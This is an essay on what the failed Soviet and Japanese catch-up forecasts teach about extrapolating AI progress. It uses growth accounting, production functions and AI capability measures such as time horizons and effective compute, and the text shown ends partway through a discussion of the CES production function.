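# What the failed forecasts of Soviet and Japanese catch-up teach about extrapolating AI progress

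## Growth accounting and the measures of AI progress

Growth accounting splits the growth of an economy's output into the part due to more inputs, such as machines, workers and schooling, and the part due to more output from each unit of input. In the 1950s and 1960s, Soviet output was growing much faster than American output, and many Western observers expected the Soviet economy to overtake the American one. Economists who did the accounting found that more inputs explained nearly all of the Soviet growth, and correctly predicted that it would slow. Observers made similar forecasts about Japan in the 1970s, and Japanese growth also slowed before Japan caught up, although better use of inputs had contributed more to growth there than in the Soviet Union.

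People now extend the curves of AI progress in much the same way. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, describes a "steady exponential increase" in the length of software tasks that the best models can complete. If anything, progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* shows progress speeding up on several measures around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports a METR finding that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

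Soviet growth was impressive too. So could AI progress stall for the same reason? The argument that it could has four premises:

1. AI progress has come mainly from more inputs, above all more computing power.
2. Those inputs cannot keep growing as fast as they have.
3. Each further unit of input adds less than the one before.
4. Gains in efficiency will not make up the difference.

If all four hold, AI progress will slow, perhaps sharply. If inputs can keep growing at the old pace, AI companies can keep making progress despite diminishing returns, as they have for years. If efficiency rises fast enough, measured progress need not slow at all, even if inputs stop growing. The larger the share of past progress that came from growing inputs, the more progress could slow if that growth stops. Even a sound version of the argument gives no date for a slowdown, and experts have not settled whether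 one is coming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), treats a plateau by 2030, continued progress at current rates and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible.

### How economists separate inputs from efficiency

The accounting starts from a production function, a formula for how much output an economy gets from given inputs. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

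Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, roads) and L is labour. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and 1% more capital gives about α% more output. A is total factor productivity, or TFP, the output per unit of all measured inputs combined. The two exponents add up to one, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. If α is one third, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, and raising it by another 26% takes twice as many additional machines as the first time. Economists call this diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of one input adds less output when the other inputs stay fixed.

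(The Cobb-Douglas form also contains an assumption about how easily capital can stand in for labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is exactly 1 here. Where the true value is below 1, the scarcer input holds output back, and piling up the other one pays off even less than the formula implies.)

Taking logarithms of both sides and differentiating with respect to time turns the function into a statement about growth rates:

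g_Y = g_A + α·g_K + (1−α)·g_L

Here g_Y is the growth rate of output, and α·g_K and (1−α)·g_L are the weighted contributions of capital and labour. Statisticians can measure the growth of output, capital and labour. They estimate the weights from market returns, on the theory that in a competitive economy each input earns roughly what it adds to output. Krugman (1994), in *The Myth of Asia’s Miracle*, gives an example in which the average worker earns $15 an hour, so an hour of work gets a weight of 15, and a $100,000 machine earns $10,000 a year in profit, so the machine gets a weight of 10,000.

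Economists find the remaining term, g_A, by subtraction, because nobody measures it directly. Suppose output grows 5% a year, capital 8% and labour 1%, and α is 0.3. Capital then contributes 2.4 points and labour 0.7, and the remaining 1.9 points are TFP growth. This is why economists call TFP growth a residual. If statisticians missed some investment and capital actually grew 10%, its contribution is 3 points and TFP growth falls to 1.3%, though nothing about the economy has changed. The residual includes the effects of better technology, better management and legal reform, along with any errors in the measured growth of output, capital and labour.

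The residual also depends on which inputs are counted. If economists measure labor only by hours worked, they attribute the gains from a better-educated workforce to efficiency. Counting schooling as an input, as the economists studying the Soviet Union did, therefore lowers the estimate of efficiency growth for the same country over the same years.

### Why growth from inputs alone runs down

Krugman gives a numerical example of a country that relies on investment. The population is constant, each worker starts with $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 of goods a year, and capital earns a 40% return. The country invests 20% of its output, which adds $2,000 of equipment per worker in the first year. At a 40% return, that equipment raises annual output per worker by $800, a growth rate of 8%.

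If equipment per worker then doubles to $20,000, output per worker rises only to about $14,000, because the number of workers has not changed. The return on new equipment falls to perhaps 30% or 25%, since a building site gains less from its thirteenth bulldozer than from its first. The country still invests 20% of its output, which is now $2,800, but this produces less growth than before. At a 30% return it adds $840, or 6%, and at 25% it adds $700, or 5%.

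Krugman chose round numbers, but the Cobb-Douglas function gives nearly the same answer. A 40% return on capital equal to one year's output means that α is 0.4. With TFP held constant, the example continues like this:

| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Return on new capital | Growth at 20% investment | Investment needed for 8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 40% | 8.0% | 20% |
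| $20,000 | $13,200 | 26% | 5.3% | 30% |
| $40,000 | $17,400 | 17% | 3.5% | 46% |
| $80,000 | $23,000 | 11% | 2.3% | 70% |

At a constant 20% investment, the country reaches the bottom row in about 21 years. Extending the first year's 8% growth over that period would give a forecast of around $50,000 in output per worker, more than twice the actual figure. A determined government might try to invest more, as the last column shows. This works for a while, but investment can rise from 20% to 46% of output only once, and by the bottom row the country would have to invest 70% of everything it made. The example also leaves out wear and tear. If machines wore out, replacing them would eventually take up the whole investment budget, and output per worker would stop growing.

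Rising TFP keeps restoring the return on capital. Better methods raise output from the existing machines, and the same 20% of that larger output buys more new machines, which are also more productive. In the long run output per worker grows at g_A/(1−α). With α at 0.4, TFP growth of 4.8% a year would sustain Krugman's 8% indefinitely without the country investing a larger share of its output. With no TFP growth, the formula gives zero. Solow (1956) had likewise concluded that without technological change, an economy's natural growth rate is just the growth rate of its labour force, which means no growth per person.

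Rich countries have grown for a century and a half, so efficiency must have been rising. Krugman cites Solow's estimate that technological progress accounts for 80% of the long-term rise in US income per person, and investment in capital for the other 20%. The Soviet figures looked odd against this benchmark. A country with America's mix can lose some investment and still grow through rising efficiency, which a country that has grown almost entirely by adding inputs can't rely on.

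### What counts as output in AI

Economists measure an economy's output in money, so "twice as much" has a clear meaning. AI has no such unit, so researchers use three main substitutes.

The oldest measure of progress in language models is pretraining loss. A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and the loss is its average error at this task, so lower is better. Loss is easy to measure and changes smoothly, but it doesn't directly measure how well a model does what people want it for. It also leaves out the later stages of training, in which developers refine a model for particular kinds of work. Bengio and colleagues note that gains increasingly come from these stages.

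The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is closer to a measure of general ability. The research group Epoch AI builds it from the scores of many models on 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. A single benchmark is useful only for a year or two, because at first every model fails it and soon afterwards every good model passes. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) worked out how to join such tests into one long scale. Their method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the two. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. Since many models have taken several of the same tests, the method can find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores (1,324 in the paper). Two models that have never taken the same test can then be compared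 through other models that have taken tests in common with each.

On this scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scored 1.05 units higher than its GPT-4, from 2023. The published index rescales these units so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI's guide to the index, only the differences between scores are meaningful.

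METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI model can complete, expressed as the time they take skilled professionals. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs each model on the same tasks, fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5 this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model itself usually finishes a task several times faster than the human. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily take over a day of somebody's job, because METR's tasks are tidier than most work and need less background knowledge. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the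 horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024.

By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of the tasks and found that their difficulty for AI barely changes as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

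Probably none of these units is the right one. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are equal only because statisticians built the scale that way. This matters for the stall argument because a slowdown in one unit can be rapid growth in another. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a roughly straight line with their capability score. By their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units a year means that horizons double about every four months. If that pace halved, horizons would still double about every eight months, which is exponential growth. The slowdowns in Japan and, at first, in the Soviet Union were likewise falls in the growth rate. The AI counterpart would be an ECI line that became less steep, so a reader waiting for the line to go flat could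 miss the slowdown.

### Inputs, efficiency and effective compute

The main input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The other obvious input is data, mostly text. Training compute depends on the model's size multiplied by the amount of data it learns from, so it already accounts for the quantity of data but not its quality. A post in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter counts better data as a gain in efficiency, much as an economist might leave schooling out of the inputs and let its effect show up in the residual.

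Researchers describe how results depend on compute with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many models of different sizes. In a common form, the loss equals a fixed floor plus a term that shrinks as a power of training compute. If the power is 0.05, for example, each doubling of compute removes about 3.4% of the remaining loss above the floor. The first doubling might cost $1 million and the tenth $512 million. Diminishing returns to compute are therefore part of the standard description of AI progress, and companies knew about them when they decided to build larger models.

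Algorithmic efficiency, the counterpart of TFP, measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early attempt to measure it in image recognition, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, halved every 16 months. For ResNet-50, a later and stronger network, it halved every 17 months. The paper notes that researchers had put much effort into these tasks and made much progress on them, and that gains on other tasks might be much smaller.

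Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. With the tripled efficiency above, a training run of 10^25 operations does what 3 × 10^25 would have done under the old method. Ho and colleagues model capability as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute, plus a term that rises as methods improve. In terms of effective compute their equation becomes

capability = k·ln(A·F)

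where F is training compute, A is now algorithmic efficiency, and k is the gain from a given proportional increase. Differentiating gives an accounting identity for AI:

yearly gain in capability = k·(g_A + g_F)

This closely resembles the economists' identity, and the procedure is similar too. Researchers measure capability, estimate compute, and attribute the rest to efficiency. Estimates of how much of AI's growth comes from compute and how much from efficiency differ widely, partly because k is so uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta models and got values from 0.12 to 0.20. At their average of 0.168, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to roughly 500 times as much effective compute. It corresponds to about 6,000 times as much at 0.12 and about 190 times as much at 0.20.

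The equation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Some methods, called scale-dependent improvements, save a larger proportion in larger runs. Where these improvements are important, growth in compute causes part of the measured growth in efficiency, so the two terms in the bracket are not separate causes.

A larger difference between the AI version and the original is where the investment comes from. In Krugman's country, all investment comes out of the country's own output, so diminishing returns slow the growth of capital. Training compute hasn't had this constraint, because AI companies have bought it with money from investors and the rest of the economy, which was very large compared with their spending. While that lasts, falling returns per operation don't stop the number of operations from growing. Whether each operation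 adds less is then much less urgent than who will pay for the next thousandfold increase and whether there will be enough chips and electricity for it.

The other difference concerns where efficiency comes from. Solow's model takes the growth of A as given, as the economic history *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important* points out. In AI its origin is fairly visible, because researchers think of improvements and use compute to test them. Cotra therefore uses a second Cobb-Douglas function for research, with researchers' labour and compute for experiments as inputs of similar importance. With equal exponents and a fixed supply of compute, making discoveries twice as fast takes four times the labour. A shortage of chips would then slow AI progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments, unless research labour grew fast enough to compensate. An AI company might be able to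 multiply its research labour if its own models can do the research, whereas Soviet planners had already moved millions of people from farms into factories and could not multiply their workforce again.

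## Forecasts that the Soviet Union and Japan would overtake the United States

It takes very little arithmetic to predict that one economy will overtake another. A forecaster notes the size of each economy, assumes that each will keep growing at a steady rate, and works out when the two lines cross. If the leader has output Y_L and growth rate g_L, and the follower has Y_F and g_F, they are level after T years, when

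Y_F·e^(g_F·T) = Y_L·e^(g_L·T)

Taking logarithms and solving for T gives

T = ln(Y_L / Y_F) / (g_F − g_L)

A follower that starts with half the leader's output and grows 3 percentage points faster catches up in about 23 years (the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by 0.03). With a growth advantage of 2 points it takes 35 years, and with 1 point, 69. An error of one point in either growth rate can therefore move the date by a decade or more, and in the 1950s Western estimates of Soviet growth differed by more than one point.

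The same formula gives dates for AI milestones if a fixed target replaces the leader, which makes g_L zero. A tenfold rise in the time horizon takes 23 months if horizons double every seven months, and 13 months if they double every four. Because growth is so fast, an error in the starting point matters less than it does for economies. If the true horizon is half the measured one, the milestone comes only one doubling time later. But the forecast still assumes that growth will continue at the same rate, and Japan's growth slowed.

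### Japan and the extended growth rate

Japan is the simpler case because Krugman questions the Soviet statistics but not the Japanese ones. By his figures, Japan's total output in 1973 was 27% of the American level, and its output per person was 55%. Its economy had grown 8.9% a year over the previous decade, compared with 3.9% for the United States. Krugman extended these trends and found that Japan would pass the United States in output per person by 1985 and in total output by 1998.

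The formula gives roughly the first date. For the second, it gives 26 years, or 1999, and even that is slightly early. Because the rates are annual, the exact gap is ln(1.089) − ln(1.039), or 4.7 points instead of 5, and the lines cross in 2001.

Krugman's argument depends less on the exact date than on what the forecast implies about individual incomes. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, and by Krugman's figures the two populations were growing equally fast. For total output to be equal, the average Japanese person would have had to produce about twice as much as the average American. So anyone who took the date seriously in 1973 had to believe that output per person would keep growing at 7.7% a year long after Japan had no richer countries left to copy.

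At the old rates, Japan would have reached about 66% of American output by 1992. It reached 42%, because its growth after 1973 averaged only 3.7% a year. American growth fell too, but by much less. Krugman also extended the new, slower trends and found that Japan's total output would not exceed America's until 2047. His figures are not quite consistent. A rise from 27% to 42% in 19 years implies a growth gap of 2.3 percentage points a year. With that gap, Japan would draw level in about 2029, 18 years before Krugman's date, even though both estimates rest on the same 19 years of past growth.

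It is harder to tell how many people believed the original projection. Krugman worked out the 1998 date himself, two decades later. He cites the titles of two influential books, Herman Kahn's *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* and Ezra Vogel's *Japan as Number One*, as evidence that people at the time took such projections "very seriously indeed". The titles show that Japan impressed people, but an author could think Japan was the best-run country in the world without expecting its total output to pass America's in any particular year.

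### The Soviet challenge in the 1950s

Western forecasts for the Soviet Union varied widely. In the mid-1950s, Time's *Communists Great Expectations* reported that Western specialists did not expect to live to see the Soviet economy overtake the American one. In a 1957 article that Krugman treats as typical of the period, the economist Calvin Hoover criticised official Soviet statistics as exaggerated, but still concluded that the Soviet economy was growing three times as fast as the American one usually had. He projected that the Soviet economy might be the larger by the early 1970s.

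That was an aggressive date even by the estimates of the time. The CIA estimated that Soviet output was 45% of American output in the late 1950s. To catch up by 1972 from that level, the Soviet economy would have needed to grow more than 5 percentage points a year faster than the American one. The CIA's figures for the 1950s suggest it was growing about 4 points faster.

Krugman also quotes the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, who warned Congress in 1959 that the gap between the two economies would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970 if Soviet industry kept growing at 8 or 9% a year. The full text of Dulles (1959) is much less alarming. He expected total Soviet growth to slow from about 7% a year to 6%, mainly because farming would not repeat its recent gains, and put Soviet output in 1970 at about 55% of American output. He assumed that the United States would grow at 3.5 to 4% a year, its best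 postwar rate, although it had recently grown at less than 3%. "The communists are not about to inherit the world economically," he concluded. A CIA estimate from 1970 put the ratio for the previous year at 51%, so his forecast was quite good.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country would lead the world in industrial output by 1970, which Dulles dismissed as wishful thinking. They disagreed mostly about the inputs to the formula. Khrushchev put Soviet industry at 50% of American industry and expected American industry to grow 2% a year. If Soviet industry grew at 8.5%, the middle of Dulles's range, it would catch up in 11 years, soon enough to meet Khrushchev's date. Dulles put the ratio at 40% and American growth at 4.5%, so catching up would take 23 years, until 1981.

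Others thought the CIA was too relaxed. The New York Times' *Soviet Economic Challenge* (1959), a letter from a staff member at Harvard's Russian Research Center, criticized Dulles for reassuring the public that Soviet industrial output would be 60% of American output in 1970, when 70 to 100% was more likely. The writer pointed out that the CIA had already put the ratio at 40% for 1956. Since then Soviet industry had reportedly grown 10% a year, while American industrial output had fallen 6%, which would make the ratio for 1958 more than 50%. But part of that increase came from the fall in American output, so a forecaster who starts from 1958 and assumes normal American growth counts the slump as a permanent Soviet gain.

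Politicians used the ratio too. In the first presidential debate of 1960, John F. Kennedy put Soviet output at 44% of American output and said he did not want to see it reach 60, 70, 80 or 90%.

### How much better statistics would have helped

The starting ratio of Soviet to American output was uncertain even when analysts agreed about what the Soviet Union produced, because they had to choose a set of prices to add up steel, bread and haircuts. The CIA's *Rubles Versus Dollars* reports that Soviet output in 1955 was 53% of American output in dollar prices and 27% in ruble prices. Each country tends to make more of what is cheap at home, so its output looks bigger when analysts value it at the other country's prices. Analysts usually took the geometric mean, 38%, which is a sensible compromise but doesn't measure any specific quantity.

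Putting all three ratios into the formula gives these overtaking dates:

| Soviet output as a share of American output, 1955 | Growing 4 points faster | Growing 3 points faster | Growing 2 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% (dollar prices) | 1971 | 1976 | 1987 |
| 38% (geometric mean) | 1979 | 1987 | 2003 |
| 27% (ruble prices) | 1988 | 1999 | 2020 |

The dates run from 1971 to 2020, and none of this spread comes from false reporting.

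Official Soviet growth figures had worse problems. Warren Nutter, an American economist who studied Soviet industry, told Congress in 1959 that the official index showed a 27-fold increase in industrial output between 1913 and 1955, as Time reported. By Western methods, the increase was fivefold or sixfold at most. Over 42 years, a 27-fold increase means 8.2% growth a year and a fivefold increase means 3.9%.

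Dulles replied to the 3.9% figure without defending the official index. He pointed out that war and upheaval had filled the years from 1913 to 1928, and that output in 1928 was only back to its 1913 level. If all of the fivefold growth came after 1928, the rate was 6.1% a year. This seems the better rate to use in a forecast, since a civil war is poor evidence of how fast a planned economy normally grows, though leaving out every bad period would make the forecast too high. The two sides also disagreed less about recent years than about the long run. The National Bureau of Economic Research put the growth of civilian industry at 7.7% a year from 1950 to 1955, while the CIA's figure, which included weapons, was about 10%.

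The sceptics' numbers would have made the forecast overtaking date later, but they still showed Soviet industry growing fast in the early 1950s. A forecaster with more accurate statistics could have made the same mistake as one who trusted the official ones, by assuming that this growth would last.

After the Cold War, the best-known complaint about statistics came from Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who wrote that the CIA and other intelligence agencies had misled presidents for 30 years about the size and growth of the Soviet economy, claiming it was about three times its real size. He wanted to abolish the CIA, partly for this reason. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2018) found that most of this charge is wrong. In the late 1950s the CIA thought the Soviet Union might overtake the United States before long if the trends continued. But in January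 1964 it announced that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5% in 1962 and 1963, from 6–10% in the 1950s.

Later CIA estimates showed little catching up. In 1970 the agency calculated that Soviet output had risen from 48% of American output in 1961 to only 51% in 1969. At that pace, it would have matched American output in about 2058. By 1984 the agency thought the ratio was falling, from 58% in 1975 to 55%.

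The CIA's estimates of the Soviet economy's size were probably too high, as Trachtenberg accepts, but not by a factor of three. Angus Maddison, an authority on historical national accounts, later estimated that Soviet output peaked at about 45% of American output, around 1975. On that basis the CIA's figure was nearly 30% too high. Some Russian economists produced much lower figures, but Trachtenberg notes that other scholars have criticised their methods as well. The exact ratio is unlikely to be settled, because it depends on the choice of prices. The trend matters more for predicting whether the Soviet Union would catch up, and the CIA had it about right from 1964 onwards.

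### Whether growth accounting gave warning

Krugman argues that economists could have known the forecasts would fail, and that some did. Researchers who did growth accounting for the Soviet Union expected to find rapid growth in both inputs and efficiency. The economist Raymond Powell compared piecing the data together to an archaeological dig. Because the Soviet Union had no market returns on capital, researchers borrowed weights from market economies at similar levels of development. They found that inputs explained nearly all of the growth, and according to Krugman, economists then predicted the slowdown "long before" it became obvious.

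In 1961, Abram Bergson of Harvard, the most prominent academic expert on the Soviet economy, published a major study of its growth. He accepted that growth in output per worker might decline but wrote that "one hesitates to assume that the reduction will soon be very consequential." His reason was that the Soviet government, unlike Western governments, could set the rate of investment by political decision. Newspapers turned this cautious passage into a forecast that Soviet output might exceed American output by 1975.

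Soviet growth slowed almost at once. The CIA economist Rush Greenslade recalled in 1966 that most analysts had expected some slowdown, but that it came suddenly, "like a horse going lame", and surprised many of them, including him. The CIA at first blamed military spending, which Soviet leaders could have reversed. Most specialists came to think only later in the 1960s that the problem was built into the way the Soviet economy grew.

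By then Bergson had seen that the Soviet Union had the same problem as the country in Krugman's example. Without rising efficiency, it could maintain its growth rate only by investing an ever larger share of its output, which left an ever smaller share for consumption. Bergson had described this in print by 1966.

The productivity figures also complicate Krugman's story. A 1967 CIA study put Soviet growth at about 6.5% a year in the late 1950s, with productivity contributing 2.8 percentage points. In the early 1960s growth was about 4.5%, and productivity contributed only 0.6 points. Someone who saw the late-1950s figures would have attributed over 40% of growth to rising productivity, and might reasonably have expected the economy to do well. Bergson later estimated productivity growth for 1950 to 1958 at 1.7% a year, which is lower but still well above zero. Productivity estimates were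 unreliable enough that economists could disagree about how much the Soviet economy depended on inputs, and productivity growth could also change quickly.

I'd therefore be wrong to credit the method with foresight about the first slowdown on this evidence alone.

It did better from the mid-1960s, when economists who used it began to argue that growth would keep falling unless the Soviet Union became more efficient. Growth did keep falling through the 1970s and early 1980s.

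### Textbooks that kept postponing the date

By contrast, American students read in the 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, the leading textbook of its day, that Soviet output was about half of American output and growing faster. Samuelson graphed both economies up to 2000, and according to Cafe Hayek's *Growing Fast and Getting Nowhere* (2006), even his lowest projection for Soviet growth was above his highest for American growth. In his projections, the Soviet Union would overtake the United States as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. Counting from 1960, those dates imply that the Soviet economy would grow faster than the American one by 2.9 or 1.9 percentage points a year.

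Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010) follows the forecast through later editions of Samuelson's textbook. By 1980 the predicted dates for the Soviet Union to overtake the United States were 2002 and 2012, 15 to 18 years later than those predicted 19 years earlier. Samuelson did not acknowledge the earlier misses and offered little explanation beyond remarks about bad weather.

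Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that textbooks between 1960 and 1980 reported faster growth in the Soviet Union than in the United States but kept the ratio of Soviet to American output constant. These claims are inconsistent, because with Samuelson's growth gaps, Soviet output would have risen from 50% of American output in 1960 to between 73% and 89% in 1980. If the ratio was still 50% in 1980, the average growth gap was zero, and the formula gives no overtaking date. Campbell McConnell's rival textbook had the same inconsistency. It put Soviet output at half the American level in 1963, growing two to three times as fast, and still put it at half in 1990. If American growth was 3%, even twice that rate would have put the Soviet Union ahead by 1986.

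By 1980 the forecasters had two decades of results, and could have concluded that either their growth rates or their original ratio had been too high. They apparently lowered their estimate of the past level and left the expected growth alone, which Levy and Peart call an "asymmetric response to past forecast errors". This mistake is separate from extending a growth rate or using bad data, either of which anyone might have done in 1961. AI forecasters, whose predicted dates have also moved, can check for this mistake by comparing the progress they assumed with the progress that followed.

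Levy and Peart blame the textbooks' models more than the authors' politics. Samuelson and McConnell relied on the production possibilities frontier, a curve showing the most that an economy can make of one good for each amount of another. They placed the Soviet Union on the curve, which assumes that it wasted nothing, so its higher investment implied faster growth. Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, who were further to the left, described Soviet institutions in more detail and avoided the mistake. In *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*, published on Bet On It, Bryan Caplan suspects that ideology would matter more in a sample that included economists firmly on the right. A handful of textbooks is not really enough evidence to choose between the two explanations.

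The economist Brad DeLong has defended the forecasters' reasoning. Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* sets out his argument and disputes it. DeLong starts from the Cobb-Douglas function and grants that the Soviet Union was less efficient than the United States, but sees no strong tendency for the proportional gap to change. A country in that position can grow faster for years by investing more, but it may never overtake the leader. Suppose it is half as efficient as the leader and invests twice the share of its output, with α at one third and everything else equal. In Solow's model, its output per worker then settles at exactly half the leader's. To get further, it would have to invest a still larger share or close the gap in efficiency, and the economists whom Krugman cites found no sign that the Soviet Union was closing that gap.

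## Why Soviet growth slowed

Economists mostly agree on how fast the Soviet economy grew. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, notes that the CIA and Grigorii Khanin, a leading Soviet critic of the official statistics, both estimated growth at 3.8% a year for 1950 to 1987. Economists also agree that growth slowed sharply over those years, but not on why.

Ofer, in *Soviet Economic Growth*, drew up growth accounts for 1928 to 1985. Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, reprints them and uses them to compare three explanations: failing innovation, too much capital for the available workers, and wasted investment. These are the postwar figures, in percent a year:

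| | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Labour | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Capital | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| All inputs, including farmland | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| TFP | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Before 1970, Soviet total factor productivity (TFP) grew about 1.5% a year and accounted for more than a quarter of all growth. By Allen's comparison, TFP grew about as fast in the 1950s and 1960s as it did in the East Asian economies during their booms. Krugman wrote that Soviet efficiency growth was, by some estimates, "virtually nonexistent", which fits the years after 1970 but not the two decades before.

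Between the 1960s and the early 1980s, output growth fell by 3.2 percentage points. Slower input growth explains 1.2 points of this, and slower TFP growth the other 2.0. Slower capital growth, the only cause of the slowdown in Krugman's bulldozer example, explains just 0.6 points, because the planners kept raising investment. By Ofer's figures, investment rose from 14% of output in 1950 to 33% in 1980, in constant prices.

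Soviet planners could do little to make the workforce grow faster than the population, because by 1980, 87% of people aged 15 to 64 were already working, compared with 71% in the United States.

If TFP growth had stayed at 1.5%, output would have grown 4% a year in the early 1980s, twice the actual rate. So a forecaster in 1970 who correctly predicted the growth of Soviet capital and labour, but expected TFP to keep growing at the same rate, would still have missed more than half of the slowdown.

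The TFP figures depend on the assumed return on capital, which Western economists usually set at 12% a year. Ofer shows that assuming 6% raises TFP growth in the 1960s from 1.5% to 2.1%. The CIA gave capital a larger weight, which lowers the 1960s figure to about 1.0%. The fall in TFP growth after the 1960s is less sensitive to this choice. With the CIA's weights, TFP growth drops to about −1.0% in the early 1980s, again a fall of 2 percentage points.

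### Falling productivity as a failure of innovation

Most specialists on the Soviet economy accepted the measured fall in TFP as real and blamed weak innovation. The country nevertheless invested heavily in research. Ofer thinks it probably spent a larger share of output on research and development than the United States did, and it employed more scientists and technicians.

The Soviet Union struggled to get new methods into factories. Research institutes were separate from the enterprises that would use their work, and managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets. Installing a new process temporarily cut production, which put the bonus at risk, and if the process worked, planners might simply raise the next target. Managers also had no competitors to fear if they kept using the old methods.

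Bergson tried to isolate technological progress by adjusting the residual for other influences, such as schooling, the movement of workers off farms, the depletion of natural resources and bad weather. For the whole economy except most services, the part he attributed to technology grew 2.9% a year in the 1950s, 1.0% in the 1960s and 0.2% in the early 1970s.

Allen objects that the research institutes and bonus rules had existed for decades, so they can't easily explain why productivity stopped growing around 1970. He also cites the cement industry, where engineers experimented at the plants and productivity improved, although under the usual theory they had almost no incentive to do so.

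Ofer's survey contains two possible answers to the objection about timing. Central planning became harder as products multiplied, and Western technology became harder to borrow cheaply. Either would make the same institutions perform worse over time, though neither clearly explains why the change was so abrupt.

### Too much capital for the available workers

Weitzman (1970), in *Soviet postwar economic growth and capital labor substitution*, dropped the Cobb-Douglas assumption that the elasticity of substitution is 1, and estimated the elasticity from the data. He used a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES function:

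Y = A·[h·K^(−p) + (1−h)·L^(−p)]^(−1/p)

Y, A, K and L mean the same as before. The parameter h, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of capital relative to labour, and p sets how hard it is to replace one with the other. The elasticity of substitution is

σ = 1/(1+p)

As p approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. As p becomes very large, σ approaches 0 and production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers. Weitzman estimated h = 0.639 and σ = 0.403, which makes p about 1.48.

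Instead of a constant α%, 1% more capital now adds

h / [h + (1−h)·(K/L)^p] percent

When σ is below 1, this number falls as capital per worker (K/L) rises. The table below compares the two functions without technical progress, starting from the same point and with α also set to 0.639.

| Capital per worker | Output per worker, Cobb-Douglas | Output per worker, CES | Gain in output from 1% more capital, CES |
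|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64% |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.43 | 0.39% |
| 4 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 0.19% |
| 8 | 3.78 | 1.89 | 0.08% |

Under Cobb-Douglas, each doubling of capital per worker raises output per worker by 56%. Under the CES function, the gains shrink quickly, and output per worker never exceeds 1.99, no matter how much capital the country adds.

An economist who assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function in growth accounting gives capital the same weight every year. If capital's true weight is falling, the economist credits too much of the later growth to capital and too little to the residual. Innovation then appears to be failing even if technology is improving as fast as ever.

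*The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) does the growth accounting both ways. *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* (Popov, 2006) reprints its growth rates, in percent a year. The last column is calculated from the others, as output growth minus TFP growth, divided by capital growth.

| | Output per worker | Capital per worker | TFP if σ = 1 | TFP if σ = 0.4 | Implied weight of capital if σ = 0.4 |
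|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–59 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.64 |
| 1960–69 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.35 |
| 1970–79 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| 1980–87 | 1.4 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 0.08 |

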